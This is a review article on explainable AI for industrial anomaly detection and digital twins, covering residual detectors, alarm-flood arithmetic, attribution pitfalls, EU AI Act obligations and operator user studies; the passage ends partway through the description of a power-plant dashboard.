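# Explainable AI for industrial anomaly detection and digital twins: practical requirements and open problems

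## Industrial monitoring, digital twins and explanations: the basic ideas

Industrial anomaly detection automatically searches measurements from a factory, power station or waterworks for signs that equipment or a process has departed from normal. Much of it now uses machine learning, often as part of a digital twin, which is a model of a specific plant that is updated with that plant's data. These models can be good at detecting anomalies without giving any useful indication of what is wrong. Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to make a model's outputs understandable to the people who have to act on them. In a plant, these are mainly the operators, who watch and run the process in the control room or in the field, and the engineers who maintain the equipment.

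### The monitored plant

A refinery and a bottling line have the same basic parts. Sensors measure quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow, and actuators such as valves, pumps and motors change the process. The *Guide to Operational Technology Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how a controller connects the two in a control loop. The sensor sends its measurement to the controller, which compares it with a target value (the set point) and computes a command for the actuator to carry out. If the water in a tank should be 2 metres deep and the sensor reads 1.9, the controller opens the inlet valve a little. These loops run continuously, with cycles of milliseconds to minutes, and one loop may supply the set point of another.

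Automatic control can hide faults. When the tank springs a small leak, the controller opens the inlet valve further and keeps the level at 2 metres. The level reading looks normal, and the leak shows up only in the valve position.

Operators follow the process on screens, where they can also change set points. An alarm alerts them to a problem they must act on. The simplest alarm compares one measurement with one fixed limit. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the IChemE Safety Centre, a chemical engineers' safety body, sets a target of about one alarm per ten minutes for each operator console, because an operator needs roughly that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood. The Safety Centre warns that operators who get too many alarms while the plant is running steadily stop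 believing them and get used to ignoring them.

Maintenance crews can repair a machine after it breaks, service it on a fixed schedule, or act on its measured condition. In *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) describe the third approach as trying to service each machine at exactly the right time. To do this, a person or a system must detect early that the machine's condition has changed.

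### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model of a particular physical system that is continually updated with data from that system. People or software use it to monitor the system, predict its behaviour or make decisions about it. *Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wind turbine. Sensors on the turbine record energy output, temperature and weather, and continuously send the readings to a virtual replica. Engineers run simulations on the replica to find out why the real turbine underperforms and how to improve it. The paper traces the practice to the simulations that helped bring Apollo 13 home, although the term itself emerged at NASA around 2010.

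The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) gives a stricter definition. A twin must mimic the structure, context and behaviour of its counterpart, take in data from it, be able to predict, and inform decisions. The definition centres on a two-way flow, in which measurements pass from the plant to the model and the model's results lead to changes in the plant or in how the sensors observe it.

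A simulation run once to choose the length of a turbine's blades is not a digital twin. Mahmoud and Lazarova-Molnar (2025), in *Explainability in Digital Twins*, describe traditional simulations as static and tied to a scenario, so the blade simulation will not change when the blades later erode. A model that receives live data but sends nothing back is usually called a digital shadow. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018) sorted the manufacturing literature along these lines and found little work on true twins and more on shadows and plain digital models.

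Whether a system that only raises alarms counts as a digital twin depends on the definition. The National Academies allow the return path to run through a person, so a monitor whose alarm leads an operator to close a valve qualifies. Under a definition that requires an automatic return flow, the same monitor would be a digital shadow. In either case, a system with a person in the return path helps the plant only if that person understands the message.

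The model inside the twin can be a simulation, which computes behaviour from rules and equations written by engineers, or a learned model, which derives the relations between signals from recorded data. Willcox and Segundo's *The role of computational science in digital twins* recommends a data-centred twin when data are abundant and decisions stay within the conditions they cover, and a mathematical model at the core when the twin must predict far beyond its data. This advice is hard to apply in many plants, which have years of records of normal operation but almost none of rare breakdowns. Researchers are actively working on hybrids of the two. Engineers can in principle read a simulation rule by rule, though a large one can become as opaque as a neural network.

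### From measurements to an alarm

An anomaly is measured data that deviates from what a model of normal operation predicts. It can be a spike far outside anything on record, or a value that is ordinary in itself but abnormal at the time it occurs. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu et al., 2026) adds a type that older classifications neglected, in which the relation between signals breaks. Fixed limits on single sensors cannot detect this break because each signal may stay within its usual range.

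To detect anomalies by residuals, engineers first train a model only on data from a period when the plant ran well. The model may be a forecaster, which computes the next readings from the latest ones, or an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its own input. A typical autoencoder compresses the readings of all sensors through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs them. The layer is too narrow to copy the readings, so the network learns to reconstruct the patterns that were common in training, and it reconstructs abnormal data badly.

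In operation, the software subtracts the model's expected value from the sensor's measured value, and the difference is the residual. Control engineers used residuals long before neural networks, with physical equations supplying the expected value. The size of the residual between an autoencoder's input and output is called the reconstruction error. The software combines many residuals into an anomaly score, a single number for how unusual the present data are, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), which uses simulated jet engines, shows a common method. The score is the average of the squared residuals in a window of time, and the threshold is the mean of the scores on healthy training data plus a multiple of their standard deviation, for instance 2.5 times.

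In an example with invented numbers, three sensors measure a cooling-water pump's motor current, water flow and outlet pressure. In healthy operation, all three rise together with demand, from 20 amperes, 100 litres per minute and 3.0 bar at low load to 40 amperes, 200 litres per minute and 5.0 bar at full load. An autoencoder trained on these data rebuilds any set of readings as the nearest combination that fits this pattern. One day, dirt in the flow meter makes it read 30 litres per minute too low, although the pump itself is working normally.

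| Sensor | Healthy range | Measured | Expected by the model | Residual | Typical healthy residual | Residual in typical units | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor current (A) | 20–40 | 34 | 32 | +2 | 1 | +2 | 4 |
| Water flow (l/min) | 100–200 | 140 | 160 | −20 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| Outlet pressure (bar) | 3.0–5.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 | +0.2 | 0.1 | +2 | 4 |

Every measurement lies inside its healthy range, so three fixed limits would not trigger an alarm. The residuals come in different units, and dividing each by its typical healthy size makes them comparable. The score is the average of the squares of these scaled residuals, which is 8 here. Suppose the scores of the healthy training data have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. With the threshold set 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, at 1.0 + 2.5 × 0.8 = 3.0, the detector raises an alarm. On an ordinary day, with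 readings of 30 amperes, 155 litres per minute and 3.9 bar, the model predicts 30, 150 and 4.0. The score is then about 0.7, so the detector raises no alarm.

Setting the threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed faults, and healthy data alone cannot show where the balance should lie. Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, use the 95th percentile of the training scores, so 5 per cent of the healthy training windows exceed the threshold by construction. That is reasonable for comparing models, but in a control room, a detector that scored one new healthy window a minute would at this rate produce 72 false alarms a day. This is half of the 144 alarms a day that the Safety Centre's target allows an operator from all sources. If the windows overlapped, the false alarms would cluster into a smaller number of alarms, but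 these would still be false.

### Why the models learn from normal data

There are usually too few examples of faults to train a model to recognise them. Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* that manufacturers design industrial machines to run reliably, so failures are rare, and that wear may take months or years to become a visible fault. Good maintenance further reduces the number of recorded faults, because crews replace parts such as bearings before they break. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) starts from this problem.

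Two real-world datasets give an idea of the scale. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues, 2025) covers 93 substations, the units that pass heat from a district network into a building. Their records span a combined 239 years of operation and include 73 faults, among them leaks, wrong settings, and pump and valve problems. *CARE to Compare* (2024) covers 36 wind turbines over a combined 89 years, with 44 labelled periods that led up to a fault.

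Labels also take work to produce. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) matched operator logs, controller fault codes and maintenance records, accepted a failure only when two of the three agreed, and sent doubtful cases to experts. Roelofs and colleagues say their fault categories should be treated as expert estimates. *Grounded Well-Condition Anomaly Detection on the Volve Field* (2026) observes that public datasets with clean labels usually have them because somebody staged the faults. The real operating history of the Volve oil field came with no such labels.

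Normal data, by contrast, accumulate on their own, and models fitted to them can do well. The autoencoders of Roelofs and colleagues detected 60 per cent of the faults before a customer reported a problem, on average 3.9 days ahead, and rarely flagged normal operation as faulty. Wen and Chen compared models fitted to normal data from the same kind of machine with MOMENT, a large model pretrained on time series from many fields. In each round, they fitted models to data from 80 simulated jet engines and tested on 20 others, where the task was to rank an engine's last 30 cycles as more anomalous than its earlier ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a small autoencoder reached 0.957 and MOMENT 0.731. Isolation Forest, an older and much simpler method, reached 0.952, so the advantage seems to come more from the normal data on similar engines than from the neural network. However,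 Wen and Chen did not train MOMENT further, and doing so on the same engine data might narrow the gap.

*Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues instead that detectors trained on labelled failures become competitive after a small number of episodes, and that maintenance archives already hold such episodes (12 to 21 in the datasets it cites) at almost no extra cost. The first claim is worth considering for any plant with a good archive. The claim about cost is hard to reconcile with the matching and guessing just described. Archives also can't contain faults that have never happened before, which are the ones operators are least prepared for.

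Detectors that learn only from normal data leave the operator to work out what is wrong. A residual detector shows only that the present differs from the past, and by how much, whereas a classifier trained on labelled faults can at least output a label such as "bearing".

### Anomaly, fault, cyberattack and root cause

An anomaly is a relation between data and a model, whereas a fault is a defect in the plant's equipment, sensors or process that can cause anomalies. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from IFAC, the international federation of control engineers, defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system from its acceptable condition. It reserves "failure" for a permanent loss of the ability to perform a required function. By these definitions, a dirty flow meter is a fault and a seized pump is a failure.

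Suppose a paper mill switches to a thicker pulp. Its pumps draw more current for the same flow, so the residuals grow and the score passes the threshold. This is an anomaly but not a fault, because nothing is broken. The operators don't need to do anything, except perhaps tell the people who maintain the model. Jensen and colleagues stress that changes in operating conditions can produce reconstruction errors indistinguishable from those of genuine faults, so a larger error alone does not show that there is a fault.

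Faults can also occur without an anomaly. Roelofs and colleagues excluded all faults in the buildings' own heating systems from their test because no sensor measured the customer's side, so a cold radiator, for example, does not show up in the substation's data.

A cyberattack is deliberate interference through the plant's computers or networks. Most faults, such as worn bearings, have other causes. But an intruder who subtracted 30 litres per minute from the flow signal would produce exactly the readings in the table above, so the detector would return the same score as it does for a fault caused by dirt.

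The root cause is the physical event or condition whose removal would have prevented the anomaly. A cyberattack that coincides with an anomaly is not necessarily its root cause. For example, an intruder may copy production data on the same afternoon that a worn seal fails and triggers an alarm. A crew can also find a fault without finding its root cause. If a blocked oil line damages a bearing, the damaged bearing is the fault and the blocked line is the root cause. Replacing only the bearing will stop the alarm temporarily, because the line is still blocked.

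Pashami and colleagues accordingly divide diagnosis into four steps: detecting an anomaly, establishing whether it is a fault, locating the fault, and estimating its severity. The residual detector in the example completes only the first step. People do the rest, with whatever help an explanation gives them.

### Explanations

In XAI, an explanation is an account that lets a person understand why a model produced a given output. The simplest way to get one is to use a model that is readable by design, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a linear equation. The pump's healthy data happen to fit a linear equation in which flow is five litres per minute for every ampere of motor current. At 34 amperes the flow should be 170 litres per minute, but the meter reads 140, and an engineer can check the shortfall of 30 in her head.

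An autoencoder with thousands of internal weights cannot be read in this way, so researchers use post-hoc explanations, which they compute after the fact. One method is to change the inputs and observe the score. In the pump example, replacing the flow reading of 140 with 170 lowers the score from 8 to 0. Changing only the current reading cannot bring it below 6, and neither can changing only the pressure reading. An engineer can thus learn, without inspecting the network's weights, that the alarm depends on the flow signal.

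Attribution, a very common form of post-hoc explanation, gives each input signal a score for how much it contributed to a model's output or to an anomaly. A residual detector provides a crude attribution without a separate explanation method, because its anomaly score is an average and each signal's contribution to it can be inspected. More elaborate methods, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients, use mathematical rules to divide a model's output among its inputs. Control room operators usually see an attribution as a ranked list or bar chart of sensors.

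For the pump, flow contributes 16 to the anomaly score, and current and pressure contribute 4 each. Flow's two-thirds share makes it the right place to start looking, though it does not show whether the cause is dirt in the meter or a leak just ahead of it. The other third comes from two sensors that are working perfectly. They have real residuals because the autoencoder took in the false flow reading along with the true ones, which lowered the expected current and pressure. The attribution explains the score exactly, but an electrician who took it as an explanation of what is wrong in the plant would go and test a healthy motor.

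## Why a plant needs different explanations from a bank or a hospital

A refused borrower who learns that her existing debts lowered her credit score has much of what she needs from an explanation. The electrician whom an accurate attribution sends to a healthy motor does not. The argument that plants need explanations of their own starts from differences like this one, and it has five premises:

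1. The person who receives the explanation has to act on a machine. She is not contesting a decision about herself.
2. She needs to understand the state of the plant more than the reasoning of the model.
3. The data are time series that depend on each other through physics and control logic.
4. Somebody can often check the explanation by inspecting the equipment.
5. Time is short, and both a missed fault and a needless shutdown are expensive.

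If these premises are true, a method that works well for credit scores may be of little use in a control room. But each has exceptions, and most of the premises describe an intensive-care unit about as well as they describe a refinery.

### Acting on a machine

Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021), in *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry*, sort the reasons for wanting explanations into two groups, trust and acceptance, and fairness and compliance. Fairness matters most when a decision is about a person, so it is not a concern when a detector flags a pump. The operator has to choose whether to carry on, switch to the standby pump, stop the line or send someone to look. The researchers, most of whom work for the automation company ABB, expect models in plants mainly to support such choices while a person stays responsible. They present this and their other claims as theses that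 still need empirical testing.

Borrowers also act on explanations. An applicant who learns that the bank would have approved a smaller loan can apply for one. A doctor who receives a model's reading of a scan, like a plant operator, uses it to decide what to do rather than to contest a decision. The distinction between acting and contesting therefore separates an operator from a refused borrower fairly well, but hardly at all from a doctor. Plants also have disputes. After an explosion, investigators and insurers ask why nobody acted on an alarm, and they need a record of what the model computed.

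The recipient of an explanation may be a team whose members need different things from the same alarm. According to Kotriwala and colleagues, a plant operator diagnosing a fault usually has to respond at once and relies on experience of that particular plant, while process and automation engineers have more theoretical knowledge and more time. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes specialists who interpret the output of predictive maintenance systems together.

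### The plant or the model

Pashami and colleagues say explanations could improve four maintenance tasks: finding the component where the problem occurred, judging how severe the deviation is and what will follow from it, choosing among repair plans, and learning why the problem arose so that designers can prevent it. A person could do all four without knowing a network's internal weights. Pashami and colleagues also claim that the success of a predictive maintenance system depends much less on accurate alerts than on operators taking relevant action. This seems overstated, because operators who get mostly false alerts have few relevant actions to take. The claim is more plausible for a detector that already works reasonably well.

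An alarm is evidence about the plant only if the model is sound, and the operator does not know whether it is when the alarm goes off. In the paper mill that switched to thicker pulp, the pumps were fine, and the useful explanation was that the model had not been trained on thick pulp. Kotriwala and colleagues therefore want an explanation to help a person judge whether the output is correct and draw the right conclusion from it. They add that operators are known to lose confidence in model-predictive control, software that chooses control actions by forecasting the process, and to switch it off. They expect operators to do the same with black-box detectors that give no explanations.

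Operators need some facts about the model, mainly whether current conditions resemble its training data, but they seldom need its full reasoning. Much the same is true of a doctor, who wants to know about the tumour more than about the model. A borrower who has been refused a loan is different, because she may want to challenge the model's reasoning.

### Signals that depend on each other

According to Kotriwala and colleagues, many plants can supply time series from several hundred signals. Popular attribution methods replace a signal's values with others from the dataset. Doing this to one signal at a time can produce states the plant could never be in.

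The cooling-water pump from the earlier example shows how large the effect can be. On the ordinary day, with 30 amperes, 155 litres per minute and 3.9 bar, the anomaly score was 0.7. Suppose a method tests the importance of motor current by replacing the 30 amperes with 20, a normal value at low load, and leaves flow and pressure unchanged. The score jumps to about 23, nearly three times the score of 8 that the dirty flow meter caused. The pump is healthy, and the score rises only because no such pump can deliver 155 litres per minute on 20 amperes. Kotriwala and colleagues considered it unclear how much such impossible samples damage the reliability of attributions. They also reported that LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction, had performed poorly on time series.

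Loan data have the same problem in a milder form. A method that varies age alone will produce impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment. Patients resemble industrial plants more closely because the body also has control loops. During internal bleeding, a faster heartbeat can keep blood pressure nearly normal for a while, much as a controller can hide a leak in a tank.

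The plant differs here because people designed it. Its pipes, set points and control logic are documented, although the drawings of an old plant are often out of date. An explanation method could use these documents to rule out impossible states or to trace how a disturbance in one loop reaches another. Physiologists know a great deal about blood pressure, but they have no design documents for a particular patient.

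### Checking by inspection

A technician who is told that a flow meter is probably dirty can open it and check, whereas a bank that refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from nine security agencies in seven countries, led by CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia. (Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors and controls physical processes.) The agencies recommend that plants train their staff to check AI output against something independent, such as a vibration or temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

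Inspection can be difficult. Pashami and colleagues point out that repairing a wind turbine takes spare parts, transport, available staff and suitable weather, and inspecting the inside of an offshore turbine takes most of these too. Technicians cannot open a furnace during a run, and a loose connection may work normally during an inspection.

Forecasts are harder to check than alarms about the present. The agencies give the fictional example of a system meant to detect failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance, whose main risk is premature replacement. If the crew replaces the part at once, the predicted failure never happens. The old part may show wear, but not whether it would have lasted another year.

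Finding dirt in the flow meter confirms the fault, but it does not confirm that the model raised the alarm because of the flow signal. A broken explanation tool that always named the flow meter first would have looked just as good in that case. To detect such a tool, a plant has to compare many explanations with many inspection findings. Hospitals can do the same with blood tests and biopsies, so the ability to check explanations against physical findings mainly distinguishes plants and hospitals from lenders.

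### Short time and costly errors

Kotriwala and colleagues distinguish the time a computer takes to produce an explanation from the time a person takes to understand it. In 2021, they knew of only one publication on explainable AI that had measured the time people take. They also cite evidence that more transparency can make people worse at noticing a model's large mistakes, apparently because of information overload. An operator with two minutes to respond may therefore be better off with less explanation. This applies less to a maintenance engineer planning next month's work.

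False alarms consume much of the operator's time. If a detector computes one score a second and only 0.05 per cent of normal scores exceed its threshold, about 43 of the day's 86,400 scores will exceed it even when nothing is wrong.

If each crossing raised an alarm, this one detector would account for 30 per cent of the IChemE Safety Centre's target of 144 alarms a day. Under the American alarm-management standard ISA-18.2, about 150 alarms a day is likely to be acceptable and about 300 is the most that one operator can manage.

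When overlapping windows make the crossings arrive in bursts, software can merge each burst into one alarm. If an average burst contains ten crossings, 43 crossings a day become about four alarms, which is tolerable for a single detector. But a plant with 50 detectors, one for each important pump or compressor, would still have about 216 false alarms a day.

To reduce false crossings to one a month by raising the threshold, engineers would have to set it at a level that only one in 2.6 million normal scores exceeds. A month of healthy data contains only 2.6 million scores, so estimating that level with any confidence would take far more than a month of data.

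CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plant owners to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. If one real fault occurs each month and the detector raises one alarm for it, about 130 other merged alarms that month are false, so the odds that a given alarm is real are about 1 to 130.

Whether the operator should shut down at these odds depends on the costs. If *p* is the probability of a real fault, shutting down is worthwhile when *p* times the cost of a missed fault exceeds (1 − *p*) times the cost of a needless shutdown. If a missed fault costs 20 times as much as a needless shutdown, the odds of a real fault must be better than 1 to 20 to justify shutting down, and the odds given the alarm alone are well below that.

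Whatever else the operator learns must raise the odds of a real fault at least 6.5-fold to justify a shutdown. By Bayes' rule, it must be at least 6.5 times as likely to appear with a real fault as with a false alarm. A bar chart that looks much the same in both cases fails this test, however faithfully it describes the model. Inspecting the pump is cheaper. If it costs a twentieth as much as a shutdown, it is already worthwhile at odds of 1 to 130. An explanation may therefore do the most good by showing people what to inspect.

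Alarms can arrive in a flood, whereas the calculation assumes that they come one at a time. The UK Health and Safety Executive found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can read a separate explanation for each alarm at that rate, so an explanation is useful during a flood only if it covers many alarms together, for example by showing that they all follow from one stuck valve.

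Intensive care resembles a plant in most of these respects. The staff have to act, they care about the patient rather than the algorithm, the signals are coupled, and false and missed alarms both do harm. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded the monitor alarms of 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days. Each bed produced 187 audible alarms a day, and nearly nine in ten of the heart-rhythm alarms that experts reviewed were false. A plant differs from an intensive-care unit in degree, because engineers can read the plant's drawings, stop it if they accept the cost, and compare it with an identical machine nearby. It differs much more from a loan decision. People who design explanations for control rooms therefore probably have more to learn from research on patient monitors than from methods tested mainly on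 a table of loan applications.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also distinguishes people subject to a decision from people who run equipment. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including scoring individuals' credit (point 5(b)) and acting as a safety component in critical infrastructure (point 2). If a decision based on an Annex III system significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives them the right to an explanation from the organisation that used the system. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

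Article 86 expressly excludes the systems in point 2, so a household that loses its water after a false alarm cannot demand an explanation under it, as a refused borrower can. Most patients can't either, because AI in medical devices normally counts as high-risk through the product laws in Annex I, which Article 86 does not cover. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left Article 86 unchanged.

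Articles 13 and 14 are the relevant provisions for operators. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The instructions must include, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to over-trust automatic output, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. These duties suit someone who has to act on a machine, but neither article prescribes a method of explanation, and both concern the system's output rather than the cause of a fault in the plant.

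These duties will not apply to many industrial detectors, because they are not safety components. Regulation 2026/1744 defines a safety component as one whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property, or one intended to prevent or mitigate such risks. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation, convenience or quality control do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

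The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the concept to infrastructure. Point 2 covers only digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and on the Commission's reading only operators that a member state has designated as critical entities. A detector in a bottling plant is outside point 2 whatever it does. Within the covered sectors, the examples are hard to reconcile:

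| System | Draft classification | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor using AI in a drinking-water network | High-risk | It is a safety component |
| Anomaly detection in grid data that supports decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | High-risk | It supports critical functions |
| Anomaly detection in grid data for a human operator to check | Not high-risk | It only enriches the operator's decision-making |
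| Warning of an impending outage, sent to the grid control centre | Not high-risk | It is one precaution among several and does not act by itself |
| Predictive maintenance for gas pipelines | Not high-risk | Independent safety systems keep working |

The two grid detectors could be the same software. The third row is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's principle that human involvement does not change a system's classification. Predictive maintenance raises a similar problem. A system that detects worn parts counts as a safety component if neglecting the maintenance could directly lead to physical harm, yet the guidelines place both of their predictive maintenance examples outside the high-risk class. The most workable reading is that a detector counts as a safety component if people depend on it for safety, but not if independent protection remains. The guidelines do tell providers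 to consider whether a backup exists.

The Commission argues that a wrong outage warning creates no outage, but this addresses only false alarms, not missed outages. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss critical safety information when the AI misses it. After some years of good service, operators can come to rely mainly on a warning system that started as one precaution among several.

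The Commission published this draft in May 2026, before the new definition of a safety component became law, so the text may still change. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy.

None of these duties applies yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through Annex I. Systems already on the market by then, and further units of the same model, stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which may include some municipal waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

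Factory machines are covered by a separate law, the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027 according to AREA (2026), a European association of refrigeration and air-conditioning contractors. Since the 2026 amendments, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, including those of the AI Act's Articles 13 and 14, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the regulation's general health and safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime, but no harmonised standards under it address AI yet.

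### What the security agencies advise

The guidance from CISA and its partners is not binding, but plants can use it now, and it deals with control rooms more directly than the AI Act does. In their generator example, the agencies require that false alarms be rare and that alarms come with context, so that staff can act on them and do not tire of them. They recommend logging AI systems' decisions for later investigation, keeping a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, and limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

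The agencies are more cautious about explanations. They encourage operators to ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reaches its outputs, and plant owners to explore models and tools that people can understand. They also note that explanation tools are designed to help developers understand a model, and call it "an open question" whether these tools would be adequate for operational technology.

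## What engineers and operators ask for

Few researchers have asked the people who would use explanation tools whether the tools suit their plant. Most published lists of what industry needs from explanations rest on their authors' judgement. The studies that did ask users are small, covering five operators at a power station, four engineers at a chip maker and eleven production planners. Nearly all of these people were judging systems they did not yet use.

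### Lists by authors and lists from users

Pashami and colleagues, who named the four maintenance tasks that explanations could improve, call their work a position paper. They say that neither researchers nor practitioners agree yet on which explanations matter for maintenance. They consider attribution, which they call feature importance, by far the most popular approach, but say it meets none of the needs they describe for maintenance decisions, namely trust, judging severity and planning complicated repairs. They support this with argument and four industrial cases rather than a survey of users.

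Two broader surveys start from the methods. *Explainable AI in Manufacturing and Industrial Cyber–Physical Systems* (Moosavi, Farajzadeh-Zanjani and colleagues, 2024) classifies explanation techniques and covers their applications, from predictive maintenance and cybersecurity to inventory management. *A survey on explainable anomaly detection for industrial internet of things* (2022), which deals with networks of connected machines and sensors, separates detectors that are explainable in themselves from those that need an added explainer. Such surveys help engineers find a method, but published methods are weak evidence of what operators want.

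Newer work can have the same limit. In *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing*, Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues (2026) apply standard explanation methods to images of castings and metal surfaces and to recordings of machine noise. They treat explainability as a core operational requirement and expect it to support trust, but they leave user studies out of scope.

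Siemens researchers interviewed 36 experts, 21 of them from Siemens, for the white paper *The rise of industrial explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2023). Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Eleven of the experts were data scientists, eight were managers and only two were service technicians. The list of roles contains no plant operators, so the paper is better evidence of what developers and managers think than of what control room staff need.

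According to Siemens, service technicians want to know how certain the AI is, look into the details, and learn the root causes of alarms. Explanation methods show which factors led the model to its output, but Siemens acknowledges that they cannot identify causal relationships in the data, so they don't give technicians the root causes. Some of the data scientists saw little use for explanation tools and preferred to look only at performance figures.

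Mević and Krivić, in *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0* (2026), interviewed four engineers at the chip maker Infineon for about 15 minutes each about virtual metrology. This technique uses a model to predict properties such as film thickness from process data instead of measuring them. The engineers wanted to know why something had gone wrong and "where to look for errors". They also wanted basic knowledge of how the algorithms work. One engineer would first run the AI alongside the existing procedure and compare the results. AI played almost no part in their daily production work, so they were describing what they expected to need.

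### The EXPLAIN project

The broadest attempt to ask users what they need was EXPLAIN, a research project that ran from May 2022 to April 2025 with eight use cases and 15 partners in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands. The partners included the automation company ABB, the mining company Boliden, the pulp producer Södra and the power company LEAG. The project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* (2025), describes how the partners worked.

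Few plants had mature AI systems, so the researchers asked operators about their work rather than about flaws in existing AI explanations. They asked what the process is for, what can go wrong, what the operator is trying to achieve, what support existing systems give, and whether those systems are always right. They then mapped what operators need to know at each stage of the process. In a pulp mill's digester, the vessel that cooks wood chips into pulp, an adjustment takes several hours to show its effect, so operators have to decide whether to believe a forecast long before they can see whether it was right.

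For some use cases, the researchers added a work domain analysis, which starts from the functions a plant must maintain and its safe operating limits. This guards against errors in interviews, where people may describe their own tasks badly.

Next, the researchers turned the needs into questions that a user might ask about the model. A ranking of sensors would answer "Where is the anomaly coming from?", a search through past anomalies would answer "Has it happened before?", and an expected trend would show how the signal should have looked. Designers can check whether a display answers such questions much more easily than whether it meets a general demand for transparency. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) similarly offers a template of seven questions for assessing what explanations an application needs, and tries it out in interviews at a manufacturer.

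The partners built prototypes and revised them with users over three rounds. Their work on forecasting and anomaly detection led them to stress the importance of showing uncertainty. Simulations cannot capture every outside disturbance, and AI models often give predictions without indicating how reliable they are. Boliden's prototype for flotation, which uses air bubbles to separate minerals from ore, showed an uncertainty band around the forecast, but participants differed in how well they understood it. Showing uncertainty seems necessary, but a shaded band may be the wrong way to do it.

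Operators also liked to see which strategies had worked in similar past situations, but the flotation prototype drew the old trends over the current ones, which could be confusing. Context, such as simultaneous alarms or logbook entries, helped users of the anomaly detector relate an unusual signal to the wider state of the plant.

The most basic mismatch was that attribution often relies on correlations, whereas operators think about how one process parameter affects another. An operator of the cooling-water pump knows that the motor drives the flow. But a model trained on healthy data can predict the motor current from the flow just as well as the reverse, so an attribution may look backwards to her even when it describes the model correctly.

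Operators also showed limited interest in the models. They found an overview of the sensors more useful than a list of forecasting models, although they liked being able to compare forecasts. In test sessions, they tended to discuss the process when the researchers wanted to hear about the model's output. Many did not distinguish the detector from the explainer added to it, so a poor explanation can make them distrust a good alarm.

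The guidebook reports most of these findings without saying how many people agreed, so it is best read as advice from practitioners who have watched users work. It advises considering whether a rule-based system or a simple statistical model would be enough, even though the project was set up to develop explainable AI.

### The Boxberg study

Dix, Koltermann and colleagues published a user study of one of the EXPLAIN use cases, *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* (2024). They built an anomaly dashboard for a 900-megawatt unit of LEAG's coal-fired power station in Boxberg, Germany. Four or five operators watch the unit around the clock, and they call a shift good when little happens. When something goes wrong, they may have to search hundreds of signals spread over many screens.

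LEAG supplied ten years of data, more than three terabytes. The researchers trained an autoencoder on periods of normal operation. An operator using the dashboard chooses a part of the plant, such as a coal pulveriser, sees its anomaly scores over time and selects an anomaly. The dashboard then explains it in up to five ways:

- It marks similar past anomalies. The software treats the reconstruction errors of the individual signals as a fingerprint and groups anomalies whose fingerprints are alike. If a similar anomaly two weeks ago came from a clogged mill, this one may too.
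- A ring chart shows how much each signal contributed, calculated by adding up its reconstruction errors over the period of the anomaly.
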